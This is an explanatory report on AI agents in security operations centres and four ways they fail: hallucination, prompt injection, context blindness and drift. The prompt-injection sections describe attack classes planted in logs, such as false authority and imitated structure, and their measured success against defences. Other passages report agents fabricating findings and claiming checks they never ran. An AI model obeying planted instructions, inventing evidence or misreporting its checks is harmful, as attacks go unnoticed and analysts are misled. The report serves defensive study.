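# Hallucination, prompt injection, context blindness and model drift in AI security operations

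## How AI security agents work and the four ways they fail

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. Large companies, government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure either run their own SOC or hire an outside provider. In the last few years, some SOCs have begun to hand part of the monitoring to AI security agents. An AI security agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, with access to security tools. It can search records, judge whether an alarm points to a real attack and, in some deployments, act on that judgment.

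Researchers and people who work with such agents repeatedly report four failures. An agent may state things its evidence does not support (hallucination) or obey instructions that an attacker planted in the data it reads (prompt injection). It may also make a judgment without a fact it needs (context blindness), or become less accurate as the world or the software around it changes (model drift).

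### Alerts, and why most of them are harmless

A SOC works from telemetry, the records that computers, networks and accounts produce about their activity, such as who logged in, which program started and which outside address a server contacted. A security information and event management (SIEM) system collects these records in one place and lets analysts search them. Detection tools scan the same telemetry and raise an alert when activity matches a suspicious pattern.

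Somebody then has to decide what each alert means. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes the usual division of labour. Tier 1 analysts, often junior, take the first look, which is called triage. Tier 2 investigates the alerts that tier 1 passes up, and tier 3 handles major incidents and hunts for intruders. Triage ends in either dismissal, which closes the alert as harmless, or escalation, which passes it on for deeper investigation. When an agent does the triage, escalation means handing the alert to a human analyst.

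Most alerts are harmless, partly because people deliberately write broad detection rules, since narrow ones miss attacks. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, call an alert a "benign trigger" when the rule worked as intended but the activity was legitimate. They replayed four days of recorded telemetry through a SIEM and sampled 1,247 alerts. More than a third of the sample, 433 alerts, came from a single rule that matches successful logins to a mail server, and none of these belonged to an attack. Another 25 were triggered by an antivirus program updating its own database.

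In triage, dismissing a real attack is a much worse mistake than escalating a harmless alert. When an analyst escalates a harmless alert, a colleague loses some time and closes it, but usually nobody looks at a dismissed alert again, and the intruder carries on.

The volume of alerts makes this worse. Estimates of the daily load vary widely. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) gives a median of roughly 100 alerts per organisation, while *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports more than 3,000 at large enterprises and adds that in many organisations nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) cites a survey by Dropzone AI that put the uninvestigated share at 55%. Dropzone sells security agents and so has an interest in a high number, but its figure isn't far from the one Fuchs gives. The best argument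 for using an AI agent is therefore that, for much of the queue, the realistic alternative is no investigation.

### One alert, from start to finish

SOCs automated some of their work long before language models. Addington's *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC* traces the history from hand-written scripts in the 2000s to "playbooks" from about 2015 and agents from 2024. A playbook is a fixed flowchart that runs the same lookups in the same order every time. It breaks when an attack departs from the path its author expected, whereas an agent chooses each lookup based on what the last one returned.

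A language model only reads and writes text. The organisation gives it standing instructions and a list of tools with a description of each. When the model writes a request for a tool, ordinary software runs the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This repeats until the model writes a verdict or reaches its request limit. In the test environment that Tsegai and colleagues built, the tools were a lookup table of machines and four kinds of search. An agent could pull other alerts by rule, machine and time, follow an internet address or user name through the records, count alerts over a period, or look for spikes and rare combinations.

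In a hypothetical alert, a rule matches a large encrypted transfer at 02:10 from a file server to an address outside the company. Data theft and backup jobs can both produce this pattern.

The agent first reads the alert, which contains little more than the name of the rule, the server, the time and the destination. It then chooses searches to find out, for example, whether this server has sent data to this address before, which account started the transfer, and whether that account did anything odd beforehand. If a search returns no log entries, that shows only that this one search found no match, but Tsegai and colleagues found that agents often treat an empty result as grounds for closing the alert. If the evidence is still unclear, the agent can search again. It eventually decides whether to dismiss or escalate the alert and writes a case note giving its reasons. The note is often all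 that a busy colleague will read. Where the organisation permits it, the agent may also block the destination address, suspend the account, or cut the server off from the network.

Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, built an agent that works in separate stages. One call to the model reads the alert and an overview of the logs, picks up to four ready-made queries, may write one more of its own, and chooses keywords for a text search. Another call summarizes the results. The call that makes the decision reads only this summary, so it misses anything the summary omits or garbles. It returns "malicious", "benign", "uncertain" or a request for more investigation, which starts a second and final round. The logs in the experiment covered only thirty minutes, from 25 minutes before the alert to five minutes after, so no query could have found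 an event from the previous week.

### Where each failure enters

A hallucination is a statement that the model presents as fact but that the evidence the agent retrieved does not support. If the agent writes that the 02:10 transfer went to the company's backup provider, but no record it read identifies the address, that is a hallucination even if the guess turns out to be right. The model can hallucinate whenever it writes about the case, whether it is summarizing search results, giving reasons for a verdict or drafting the note.

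Prompt injection is text in the data a model reads that the model treats as an instruction. It works because the organisation's instructions, the alert and the search results all reach the model as text, and outsiders write some of that text. Anyone who visits a public web server can leave words of their choice in its log, and anyone who sends an email chooses the subject line. Of the four failures, only this one requires an adversary. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) left it off the list of risks they put to 25 SOC practitioners because the list covered consequences and they considered prompt injection an attack technique, but the practitioners repeatedly brought it up.

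Writers use different terms for context blindness. Addington calls it "context collapse" and gives the example of an agent that sees a server working unusually hard, misses the maintenance window recorded in another database, and stops a backup. Thurner and colleagues describe a similar problem as "generic outputs" and "inadequate contextualization". One SOC manager told them that a language model kept flagging the company's nightly backups as suspicious, because large encrypted transfers at night look like theft to a system that doesn't know the schedule. Here context blindness means judging without a record or piece of local knowledge needed to judge correctly. Sometimes the record existed but the agent never looked for it, so the failure occurred when the agent chose its searches. In other cases the knowledge was in a system the agent could not reach, or only in a colleague's head, so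 the failure was there before the alert arrived. A newly hired human analyst has the same trouble, so Addington counts stale records and breaches of change control as general hazards of SOC work that agents can amplify, and treats hallucination and injection separately as faults specific to language models.

Context blindness and hallucination overlap in practice. About half of the practitioners interviewed attributed hallucinations to missing context, and in many cases they may well be right. The two still need different names because they leave different evidence, which an analyst can find by comparing the case note with the records the agent retrieved. If the records don't support a statement in the note, the agent hallucinated. If they support every statement but the verdict is still wrong, the agent was missing context.

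Model drift is a change over time in how well an agent performs, and it isn't tied to any one step in the sequence. Almost all of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees connected it with new methods of attack. Drift can also occur when the vendor replaces the underlying model, or when the organisation renames a field in its logs and a search that used to work returns nothing.

If the 02:10 transfer was theft and the agent closed the alert as a scheduled backup, any of the four failures could be the cause.

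- Hallucination: no search returned anything about the destination, and the model wrote that the address belonged to the backup provider.
- Prompt injection: the intruder had planted an instruction in a file name, the file name appeared in the log, and the model followed it.
- Context blindness: the server did run nightly backups until last month, when the company moved them to another machine. The agent saw the old pattern in the logs and had no access to the record of the move.
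- Model drift: the agent escalated an identical case when the company tested it in the spring. In the summer the vendor switched models, and the new one runs fewer searches before closing.

Whichever way the agent fails, the queue shows the same closed alert. To tell hallucination, prompt injection and context blindness apart, someone has to read what the agent retrieved and compare it with what the agent wrote and with the information available to it. Drift is a change over time, so it won't show up in any single case. A drifted agent's individual mistakes will usually look like one of the other three failures, but they will happen more often than before.

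### Counting the mistakes

A false negative is an attack alert that the agent dismissed. A false positive is a harmless alert that it escalated. Tsegai and colleagues combine these counts into three measures:

- False-negative rate: dismissed attacks divided by all attacks.
- Investigation load: escalated alerts divided by all alerts.
- Harmless share of dismissals: harmless alerts dismissed, divided by all alerts dismissed. Statisticians know it as negative predictive value.

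An example shows why this list leaves out plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct. Three agents each review the same 1,000 alerts, of which 20 belong to attacks. One dismisses every alert, one escalates every alert, and a selective one escalates 18 of the attack alerts and 60 harmless ones.

| | Dismisses everything | Escalates everything | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks escalated | 0 | 20 | 18 |
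| Attacks dismissed (false negatives) | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| Harmless alerts escalated (false positives) | 0 | 980 | 60 |
| Harmless alerts dismissed | 980 | 0 | 920 |
| Accuracy | 98% | 2% | 93.8% |
| False-negative rate | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| Investigation load | 0% | 100% | 7.8% |
| Harmless share of dismissals | 98% | no dismissals | 99.8% |

The agent that dismisses every alert is useless because it misses every attack, yet it is 98% accurate, more than four points above the selective agent. Its investigation load is also perfect, and 98% of its dismissals are harmless simply because 98% of the alerts were harmless. Only the false-negative rate shows the failure. Used alone, however, that rate would favor the agent that escalates everything and saves no work, so it is usually read together with the investigation load.

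The share of dismissed alerts that are harmless can also mislead, because it depends on the proportion of attacks in the queue. In the sample that Tsegai and colleagues used, 225 of the 1,247 alerts were attacks, about 18%, against 2% in the example above. If the selective agent worked on that sample with the same 10% false-negative rate and the same tendency to over-escalate, the harmless share of its dismissals would fall from 99.8% to about 97.7%. The share of dismissed alerts that hide an attack would rise roughly tenfold, even though the agent had not changed. A figure of this kind from a vendor's trial therefore means little without the share of attacks in the trial.

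In daily operation, the false-negative rate is also harder to measure than the investigation load. Every SOC knows its investigation load because its staff receive the escalated alerts. Calculating the false-negative rate requires the ground truth, meaning the correct answer for each alert, and usually nobody has determined it for dismissed alerts.

### Who uses these agents, and for what

Estimates of adoption in 2026 range from under 5% to nearly 80%, mostly because the surveys count different things. The highest figure comes from *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), a survey of 444 practitioners for the training organisation SANS. It found that 79% use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have made them part of a defined workflow, while the other 43% use them informally. Very little of this use necessarily involves an agent. *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as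 a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reports on a narrower survey, in which the threat-intelligence firm Flashpoint asked security teams about agentic AI. A quarter actively use it in defence, 20% are running closed pilots, 35% are looking at adoption within one to two years, and 20% have no plans. The lowest figure comes from the research firm Gartner, which estimates that stand-alone SOC agents have reached 1% to 5% of their market, compared with 20% to 50% for AI assistants inside existing products. Gartner's estimate is relayed by Dropzone AI, which sells stand-alone agents and so has little commercial reason to favour a low figure.

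The most useful single estimate is probably that a quarter of security teams use agents in some active role. Vendor surveys report around 40%, but they cover AI in the SOC more broadly.

Teams in the Flashpoint survey that use or are piloting agents give them tasks such as retrieving information and prioritising alerts, as well as more active work such as blocking internet addresses and updating blacklists. Few organisations let an agent act alone. In a survey by the security vendor Darktrace, 14% of respondents allowed AI to take some remedial actions independently, 70% allowed it to act with human approval, and 13% allowed it only to make recommendations. Executives were more likely than other respondents to believe that their AI could act independently (18%).

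It is unclear whether the Darktrace scale counts closing an alert as an action, even though this is the highest-stakes decision a triage agent makes. Vectra AI's *Agentic SOC explained* cites a more relevant survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners, in which 57% of teams running AI in the SOC require a human to review every verdict. In the other 43%, an agent may be able to dismiss an alert that no person ever reads.

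## Hallucination: findings the evidence does not support

### Why language models guess

A hallucinated finding usually reads like a genuine one because the model produces both in the same way. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict what text is likely to come next. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) shows that this alone is enough to make a model write false statements, even if all its training data is true.

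Their proof compares writing true statements with recognising them. Take an even mix of true statements and random false ones, and sort them by how probable the model finds each one. A model that wrote only true statements would sort the mix almost perfectly. It follows that a model that sorts badly must also write falsehoods, and the proof sets a minimum rate:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − (number of valid answers ÷ number of false ones) − calibration gap

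The last two terms are usually small. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and pretraining tends to shrink the calibration gap, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies. Sorting right answers from wrong ones is easy when the truth follows a pattern, as in spelling, but birthdays don't follow one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong immediately after pretraining.

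Much of what a SOC needs to know, such as which company owns an outside address or which account runs the backups, can't be inferred from general patterns, any more than a person's birthday can. The training data also almost certainly never covered an organisation's internal systems. The agent therefore has to look such facts up, and if the lookup fails, the model can still write something plausible.

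Developers then train the model further, partly to remove these errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring undermines this effort. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know".

In a follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the same team (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested four frontier models from late 2025 on 4,326 short factual questions. They then repeated the test with a simple safeguard, in which each model answered twice, compared its two answers, and gave no final answer if they disagreed. The shares of wrong answers below follow from the published scores.

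| Model | Correct, without safeguard | Correct, with safeguard | Wrong, without safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The safeguard removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers for three of the models and a third for Claude. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. A somewhat newer model also combined higher accuracy with frequent wrong answers. According to the technology site Live in the Future, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis found that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, set a record of 57% on a test of knowledge, but gave a wrong answer nearly nine times out of ten when it didn't know the right one.

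It is less certain that the scoring causes the guessing. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions to open models at different stages of training and counted the citations they invented. Fabrication rose from 4.8% before the later stages of training to 56.7% after them, and asking for citations raised it sharply in the fully trained models. But it did not rise most on the questions where bluffing was most tempting, although Naboulsi had predicted that it would. A model that was only obeying a request for sources might behave the same way. To prove that the reward is the cause, someone would have to change the reward during training and see whether fabrication changes.

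*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two other explanations for hallucination. It describes a proof by Xu and others that no language model can match the truth on every possible input, and it notes that the people who rate answers during training prefer ones that agree with them. The proof counts any departure from the right answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know". That is a good answer for a SOC, so the proof is less of an obstacle to a cure than it seems.

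### Four forms in security work

An agent may invent an indicator of attack, meaning an address, file or account that marks activity as hostile, and this tends to cause needless disruption. *From Promise to Peril* (Abuadbba, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) argues that a made-up attack path leads a team to defend against something that cannot happen, and that made-up stolen credentials distract it from the real threat. The paper offers no measurements. Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) recorded a related case in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*. They asked GPT-4o mini which address was responsible for a port scan, in which an intruder tries one network port after another to find a way in. The model named the machine under attack. When they began by asking whether there was any evidence of a scan, it compared connections port by port and found the right address. An agent that could block addresses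 and acted on the first answer would have cut off the victim and left the scanner running.

A wrong query or field name is more likely to cause a missed attack than a badly formed command, which returns an error that the agent can see and correct. A query that runs but looks in the wrong place returns nothing, and agents often take an empty result as a reason to close the alert. In another of Jajodia and colleagues' examples, the question was whether an attacker had visited a web address that pointed to a file. Claude 3.5 Sonnet searched for addresses ending in a handful of program and archive types, found none, and reported that the results showed no such visit. The results supported only the conclusion that the search had found no programs or archives. The attacker had opened a PHP page, a type missing from the search.

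An agent can invent an attack story by joining unrelated events into one intrusion. Russinovich, Salem and colleagues explain in *The Price of Intelligence* that a model builds each word on the ones before it, so it may invent a justification for an early mistake. An agent that begins by calling an odd login "the initial compromise" is then likely to describe a routine software update as the intruder's next step. Such stories usually cause disruption because staff isolate machines that were never at risk. An agent can also miss an attack by inventing a harmless story, such as explaining away a data theft at 02:10 as a nightly backup.

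Finally, an agent may report a check that it never made. For example, it may write that no other machine contacted the suspicious address without having searched for one, or that the owner has reset the password when nobody has recorded a reset. This mostly leads to missed attacks. Even when the agent correctly identifies the intrusion, a colleague who believes someone has already contained it will stop looking.

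### SIABench: 25 incidents and 135 alerts

Jajodia and colleagues at Concordia University and Canada's defence research agency built SIABench, a benchmark that measures how well models investigate. The main part has 25 attack scenarios with 229 questions, drawn from websites that train junior analysts. The evidence includes recorded network traffic, copies of computer memory, malicious files, phishing emails and logs. The team reworded the questions so they no longer gave away part of the answer, and removed names that might link a scenario to a published solution.

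Eleven models took turns running the same agent. It plans a step, runs a command on a Linux machine, summarises the output and plans again, until it answers, gives up or runs out of turns. The researchers sorted the causes of failure into five groups:

- Wrong commands: the model uses a tool incorrectly and gets errors.
- Loops: it repeats nearly the same command without making progress.
- Hallucination: it makes up an answer, or simulates a result, with no evidence.
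- Shallow investigation: it seizes on an obvious keyword and ignores other lines of inquiry.
- Question dependency: it fails an early question, and later ones that build on it fail too.

In the table, "average correct" is the average score per scenario. The three columns after it show shares of all questions.

| Model | Scenarios fully solved | Average correct | Wrong answer | Gave up | Ran out of turns | Main causes of failure, in order |
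|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 8 | 81.7% | 11.5% | 1.6% | 5.2% | Dependency, commands |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 80.7% | 14.9% | 0.4% | 3.9% | Dependency, commands |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 71.0% | 23.6% | 7.4% | 0% | Dependency, shallow, commands |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 57.9% | 19.2% | 25.8% | 0.4% | Dependency, shallow, commands |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 1 | 49.3% | 43.2% | 6.6% | 1.7% | Dependency, shallow, commands |
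| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 | 41.6% | 35.8% | 26.2% | 0% | Dependency, shallow, commands |
| o3-mini | 1 | 41.1% | 58.1% | 0.9% | 0.4% | Shallow, dependency, hallucination |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 32.5% | 46.3% | 24.9% | 0% | Dependency, commands, shallow |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0 | 23.3% | 42.6% | 11.4% | 22.7% | Loops, commands, dependency |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 16.5% | 40.2% | 9.2% | 34.1% | Loops, commands, hallucination |
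| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 7.0% | 23.1% | 8.3% | 62.9% | Loops, commands, hallucination |

Even the best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, got every question right in only 8 of the 25 scenarios, though that is better than its average score of 82% would suggest. Each scenario has about nine questions. If mistakes fell at random, Claude would answer all nine correctly in about one scenario in six. It did so in nearly one in three, so its mistakes must cluster in particular scenarios. That fits with question dependency being the most common cause of mistakes.

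This table probably understates hallucination, because its hallucination category covers only answers that a model made up from nothing. That category ranks third for o3-mini and the two smaller Llama models, and is outside the top three for the other eight. The "wrong answer" column counts every confident answer that was incorrect. Most of those are probably hallucinations in the broader sense of statements the evidence doesn't support, whatever went wrong earlier in the investigation.

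The newer models also fail less visibly. GPT-4o gave up on 25.8% of the questions and got 19.2% wrong, so more than half of its failures were obvious. GPT-5 failed far less often, but it almost never gave up, and about three-quarters of its failures were confident wrong answers. SIABench gives no credit for giving up, so it rewards guessing in the way that Kalai and colleagues criticise. In a SOC, an agent that gives up can pass the alert to a person, which is much better than a wrong answer.

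The researchers tested consistency by running every task three times with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using settings meant to make the output identical. Scores varied fairly little in most categories. Claude was steadier, and GPT-4o fluctuated more on medium and hard tasks. The models often chose different commands for similar questions, and one bad command could change the final answer. The researchers did not repeat this test with the two strongest models, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so their consistency is unknown.

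The study checked whether models had memorised published solutions. GPT-5 got 17 of 20 questions right on exercises that appeared after its training data ended, which suggests that its main score is mostly not due to memorisation.

The second part of SIABench tests how four models triage 135 network alerts, of which 55 came from attacks and 80 were harmless.

| Model | Attacks dismissed, of 55 | Harmless alerts called attacks, of 80 |
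|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 1 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8 | 34 |

GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 98% on the larger set of alerts and 97% on the smaller. But its false-negative rate was 5.5%, compared with 1.8% for Claude, a difference of two alerts that could easily be due to chance.

Results are likely to be worse in a real SOC, because every alert here came with the recorded traffic needed to judge it, so the agent never had to work out where to look. Judging a single alert from supplied evidence is also much easier than reconstructing an intrusion, which is probably why the same models that triaged almost perfectly could fully solve only a fifth to a third of the scenarios.

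### Google's study of incident summaries

*Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can summarise an investigation that people have already finished. This should be easier than finding the answer, which is what SIABench tests. The researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the case notes from 50 real incidents at Google from 2022 and 2023, and 18 of the company's security analysts judged and edited the summaries. The experiments ran in the second half of 2024, and the model is now well out of date.

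Analysts first compared the model's summary with the one a colleague had written at the time, without being told which was which. They preferred the human summary in 61% of 211 comparisons. They pointed out factual errors in the model's summary in 42% of comparisons and missing details in 35%, but criticised the facts in the human summary in only 4%.

The other 58% of the model's summaries may also have contained errors, because the analysts were explaining a preference and had no particular reason to list every mistake. In a second experiment, the analysts had to correct the summaries, and 44 of 75 (59%) needed at least one factual fix. Another 27 (36%) needed none, and the analysts gave no answer for the other four. For the share of summaries that were accurate, 36% is probably a better estimate than 58%.

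Some of the errors were small, such as using Google's internal codename for an incident as the name of the malware. Others would have mattered. One summary implied that malware had been blocked before it could run, although its first stage had run. Another included a guess about how a key had leaked. A third overstated the importance of a compromised machine by implying that it ran a machine-learning model. Several described work that nobody had recorded, including one that said the project's owner was "working to improve security measures".

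The model's instructions were to stick to facts, make no assumptions, and state in two or three sentences what was done to resolve the incident and what the current status or next steps were. The instructions did not cover what to write if the notes contained no such step. This omission may well explain some of the invented repairs, though the study did not test it.

The drafts were still useful as a starting point. Two other analysts compared the edited drafts with the original human summaries and preferred the edited drafts in 77% of 150 comparisons. But several of the analysts who edited the drafts complained about the effort of checking each fact, and one said it took longer than writing from scratch when the model had made things up.

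### Remedies and their limits

The most common remedy is retrieval, which means giving the model relevant documents to work from. A security agent already does this whenever it searches the logs. Retrieval helps with facts the model never learned, but Kalai and colleagues point out that the usual scoring in training still rewards guessing when a search doesn't settle the question. Naboulsi cites a study that found fabrication rates of 17% to 33% in commercial legal research tools, even though these tools look up real cases before answering. Google's model also made things up despite having the complete case notes.

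Letting the agent answer "cannot be determined", and telling it when to do so, also helps. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a mistake in the question itself. If a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, then answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than t sure of being right. For t = 0.9, the penalty is nine points. A SOC that considers a missed attack 99 times as bad as a correct dismissal is good would set t at 0.99, and the agent should then dismiss an alert only when it is more than 99% sure the alert is harmless.

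Penalizing wrong answers works only if the model can judge its own confidence, and so far models do this badly. When Kalai and colleagues set the penalty at three or nine points, all four frontier models scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered. The smaller open models that Naboulsi tested almost never declined to answer, even when the instructions allowed it. Training may help more than instructions do. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that giving models a moderate reward for "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without severely hurting performance, especially in larger models. The evidence it highlights comes from mathematics problems, so the result may not carry over to security logs. Declining to answer also takes staff time, since every "cannot be determined" becomes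 an escalation.

The best remedy for a SOC is to make the agent link each claim to a specific record. Kramer and colleagues suggest a similar approach for summaries, in which the model checks that every finding matches a statement an analyst wrote down. Relying on the model for this check is risky because agents that review their own work often make it worse. Ordinary software can do part of the checking instead.

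An agent's citations are easier to check than those in Naboulsi's study, where asking for citations led models to invent more of them. Those models were citing published literature, so checking whether a source existed required an outside search. An agent's evidence sits in the organisation's own systems. If each record has an identifier, a program can instantly look it up and reject any claim whose record doesn't exist or was never retrieved.

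The same approach catches claims about checks that never happened, provided that the software running the agent's searches keeps its own log of them. If a search appears in the case note but not in the log, the claim is false. When the agent claims that something is absent, there is no record of it to cite, so the agent has to cite the search itself, including which logs it covered, over what period and with what filter. With that citation, a reader could have seen that Claude's search for visited files left out PHP pages.

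None of these checks shows that a record supports the claim attached to it. Suppose the agent investigating the 02:10 transfer names the backup provider as the destination, and this time cites a log entry from May in which the same server contacted the same address. The entry is real and the agent did retrieve it, so the claim passes every automatic check. But the entry doesn't show who owns the address, and if the intruder broke in before May, it may record an earlier theft.

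Catching this error requires reading the record and comparing it with the claim. Russinovich and colleagues describe groundedness checkers, programs that compare a model's output with reliable sources. They also recommend expert review for critical uses, but warn that experts get tired and can trust a machine too readily. A link to the record still makes the reviewer's job much shorter, because the reviewer can open the May entry and see at once that it contains nothing about a backup provider.

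## Prompt injection: instructions hidden in the evidence

Checking a case note against the records works only if the agent uses the records purely as information. In a prompt injection, a record also contains an instruction, and the agent follows it. The attacker doesn't need access to the agent or knowledge of which model the organisation uses. The attacker only needs to put text where the agent will later read it.

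### One stream of text

Most software keeps commands and data apart. A program that looks up a customer in a database can send the query and the customer's name separately, so the database never runs the name as a command. Language models have no equivalent, because instructions and evidence reach them as one sequence of text.

Developers put markers in the sequence to show where the standing instructions end and a tool's output begins. The model learns in training to respect these markers, but nothing forces it to. Russinovich and colleagues explain that pretraining takes no account of instructions. Later training uses examples to teach the model which instructions to follow, but the model follows this training less reliably on text unlike those examples. An organisation also cannot screen the text as strictly as it would a date or an account number. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*,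 point out that natural language has no fixed format to check against and that people can phrase an instruction in countless ways.

Refusing every instruction found in the data wouldn't solve the problem either, because attackers can also plant false information. A colleague's note that a server is due for maintenance should change the agent's verdict, but a forged note may look the same, so the agent has to know who wrote it. Plain text doesn't include that information unless the software around the model adds it.

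### Why security work is unusually exposed

An attacker can put text in front of a security agent simply by attacking the system it monitors. Systems record failed logins, rejected requests and suspicious emails precisely because they may be hostile. With an office assistant, the attacker has to get a document or email in front of it and hope that somebody asks about it. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) note in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that a single request can carry both the intrusion and the instruction to overlook it. The sender needs no password or prior access to the network.

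An office assistant can ignore messages from outside the company with some loss of usefulness, but a SOC can't, because those messages are its evidence. If the SOC removed everything an outsider could have written, its AI agent would often have no way to tell an attack from ordinary traffic.

The injection can cause three kinds of harm. Most directly, the agent may dismiss a real attack, as in the example of the 02:10 transfer. The agent may also escalate the alert correctly but write a summary that leaves out the theft or blames the wrong machine, so the analyst who picks up the case starts from a false account. Finally, an agent with permission to act may do something harmful, such as blocking a customer's address, cutting a healthy server off from the network or sending confidential records to the attacker.

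### Forty-eight tests on one small model

Pandey and Bhujang measured how often planted text works against a model that reads logs. They generated artificial records of common attacks and gave them to gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The model had to label each log, summarise it or recommend a response. The planted text fell into four classes:

- Blunt orders: the text tells the model to disregard its task.
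- False authority: the text claims to come from someone whose word should settle the matter.
- Imitated structure: the text copies the format of output that the model would normally trust.
- Disguised instructions: the text is made to look like encoded data.

The researchers tested each class on each task under four levels of defence. That made 48 conditions, each with 120 malicious logs and 80 harmless ones. An attack counted as successful if the model labelled the malicious log benign, recommended no action, or wrote a summary that left out the attack or agreed with the planted verdict.

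The table shows the average success rates. The last column, calculated from the published results, covers only false authority and imitated structure.

| Defence | Labels | Summaries | Advice | All tasks | Two strongest classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 38% | 21% | 26.6% | 50.5% |
| Data marked as untrusted | 8% | 31% | 13% | 17.3% | 33.2% |
| Marking and keyword filter | 11% | 19% | 9% | 13.2% | 22.5% |
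| Marking and fixed output forms | 12% | 16% | 8% | 11.8% | 23.5% |

With defences in place, the average attack success rate fell from 26.6% to 11.8%, but that average understates the risk. Half of the conditions used disguised instructions, which never worked, or blunt orders, which rarely did. A real attacker would use the other two classes, and even the best defences let through more than one in five of those attacks.

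Summaries were more vulnerable than labels at every level of defence. With no defence, imitated structure corrupted 96% of summaries. The model left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act, but it never explicitly called the attack benign. A SOC that checked only for a wrong label would have found no problem. Defenders therefore have to compare the summary with the log, even when the label is correct.

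Blunt orders are the best-known form of prompt injection and the first that most people would test. They never changed a label in any condition, so a SOC that tried only these would have concluded that its agent was immune. But false authority got 68% of undefended attacks labelled benign, and blunt orders still corrupted up to 15% of summaries.

Earlier research is a poor guide to which attacks to test. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulator that predicted the model's behaviour from earlier publications. It predicted that blunt orders would suppress 92% of undefended attacks in the labelling task, but they suppressed 0% with the live model. Its prediction of 95% for imitated structure in undefended summaries was almost exactly right. Across all 48 conditions, its predictions correlated only weakly with the real results (0.22 to 0.47, depending on the task). A test suite drawn from the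 same publications would contain many attacks that no longer work, so passing it would prove little.

The exact percentages apply to one outdated model, which had no tools and read artificial logs. Those logs were probably easy to judge. The model labeled no attacks benign in the blunt-order tests, but it dismissed 8 of 55 attacks in SIABench, where nobody was trying to mislead it. Real evidence is more ambiguous, which may make it easier for planted text to change the verdict. But real logging systems cut off and reformat text, which could make some injections fail.

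### When the planted text reaches the model

An injected instruction can only work if the model reads it. The Emerging Evaluations Project tested how much this matters in *The blind sentinel*, using a summarising tool that searched a collection of logs and gave the model the entries that best matched the analyst's question. The attack succeeded if the summary passed on the attacker's contact address. Across five small open models and nine conditions, it succeeded in 362 of 2,250 runs (16.1%).

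That average combines very different results. When the collection held only ten logs, one of them planted, the attack succeeded in 60.4% of runs. With 50 or 100 logs, no condition exceeded 14%. Four of the nine conditions had no successes, but in two of those the search never retrieved the planted log, so the attack never reached the models. Anyone testing an agent this way therefore has to confirm that the planted text reached the model before counting a zero as a pass.

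The ten-log result is the most relevant to a security agent. The project lists narrowly filtered investigations among the situations that produce small batches, and an agent investigating one alert filters this way. It limits its searches to one server, one account and a few minutes. The attacker's own records are likely to be among the few that remain, so a large volume of logs in the SIEM offers little protection if the agent reads only ten of them.

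The models also differed widely. In the ten-log condition with a single planted entry, Qwen 2.5 7B followed the instruction every time and Mistral 7B 90% of the time. Phi-3 Mini was the most resistant overall, following planted instructions 2.4% of the time on average over the nine conditions. A model may ignore a planted instruction because it is bad at following instructions in general, so the most resistant model isn't necessarily the best choice. All five models are much weaker than current leading models, and the tool's standing instructions contained no warning about untrusted text.

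*Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, by the security company LevelBlue's SpiderLabs research team, shows how an altered summary can mislead an investigation. The team gave log entries from three common services to three unnamed models, and every model produced a summary with a false source address. One also named a payroll computer as the origin of a failed login and recommended reviewing the false address for signs of compromise. An analyst who trusted that summary would have searched the wrong machine while the attacker carried on elsewhere. These were proofs of concept with simple chatbots, and LevelBlue does not report how many attempts failed, so they show that the attack is possible but not how often it works.

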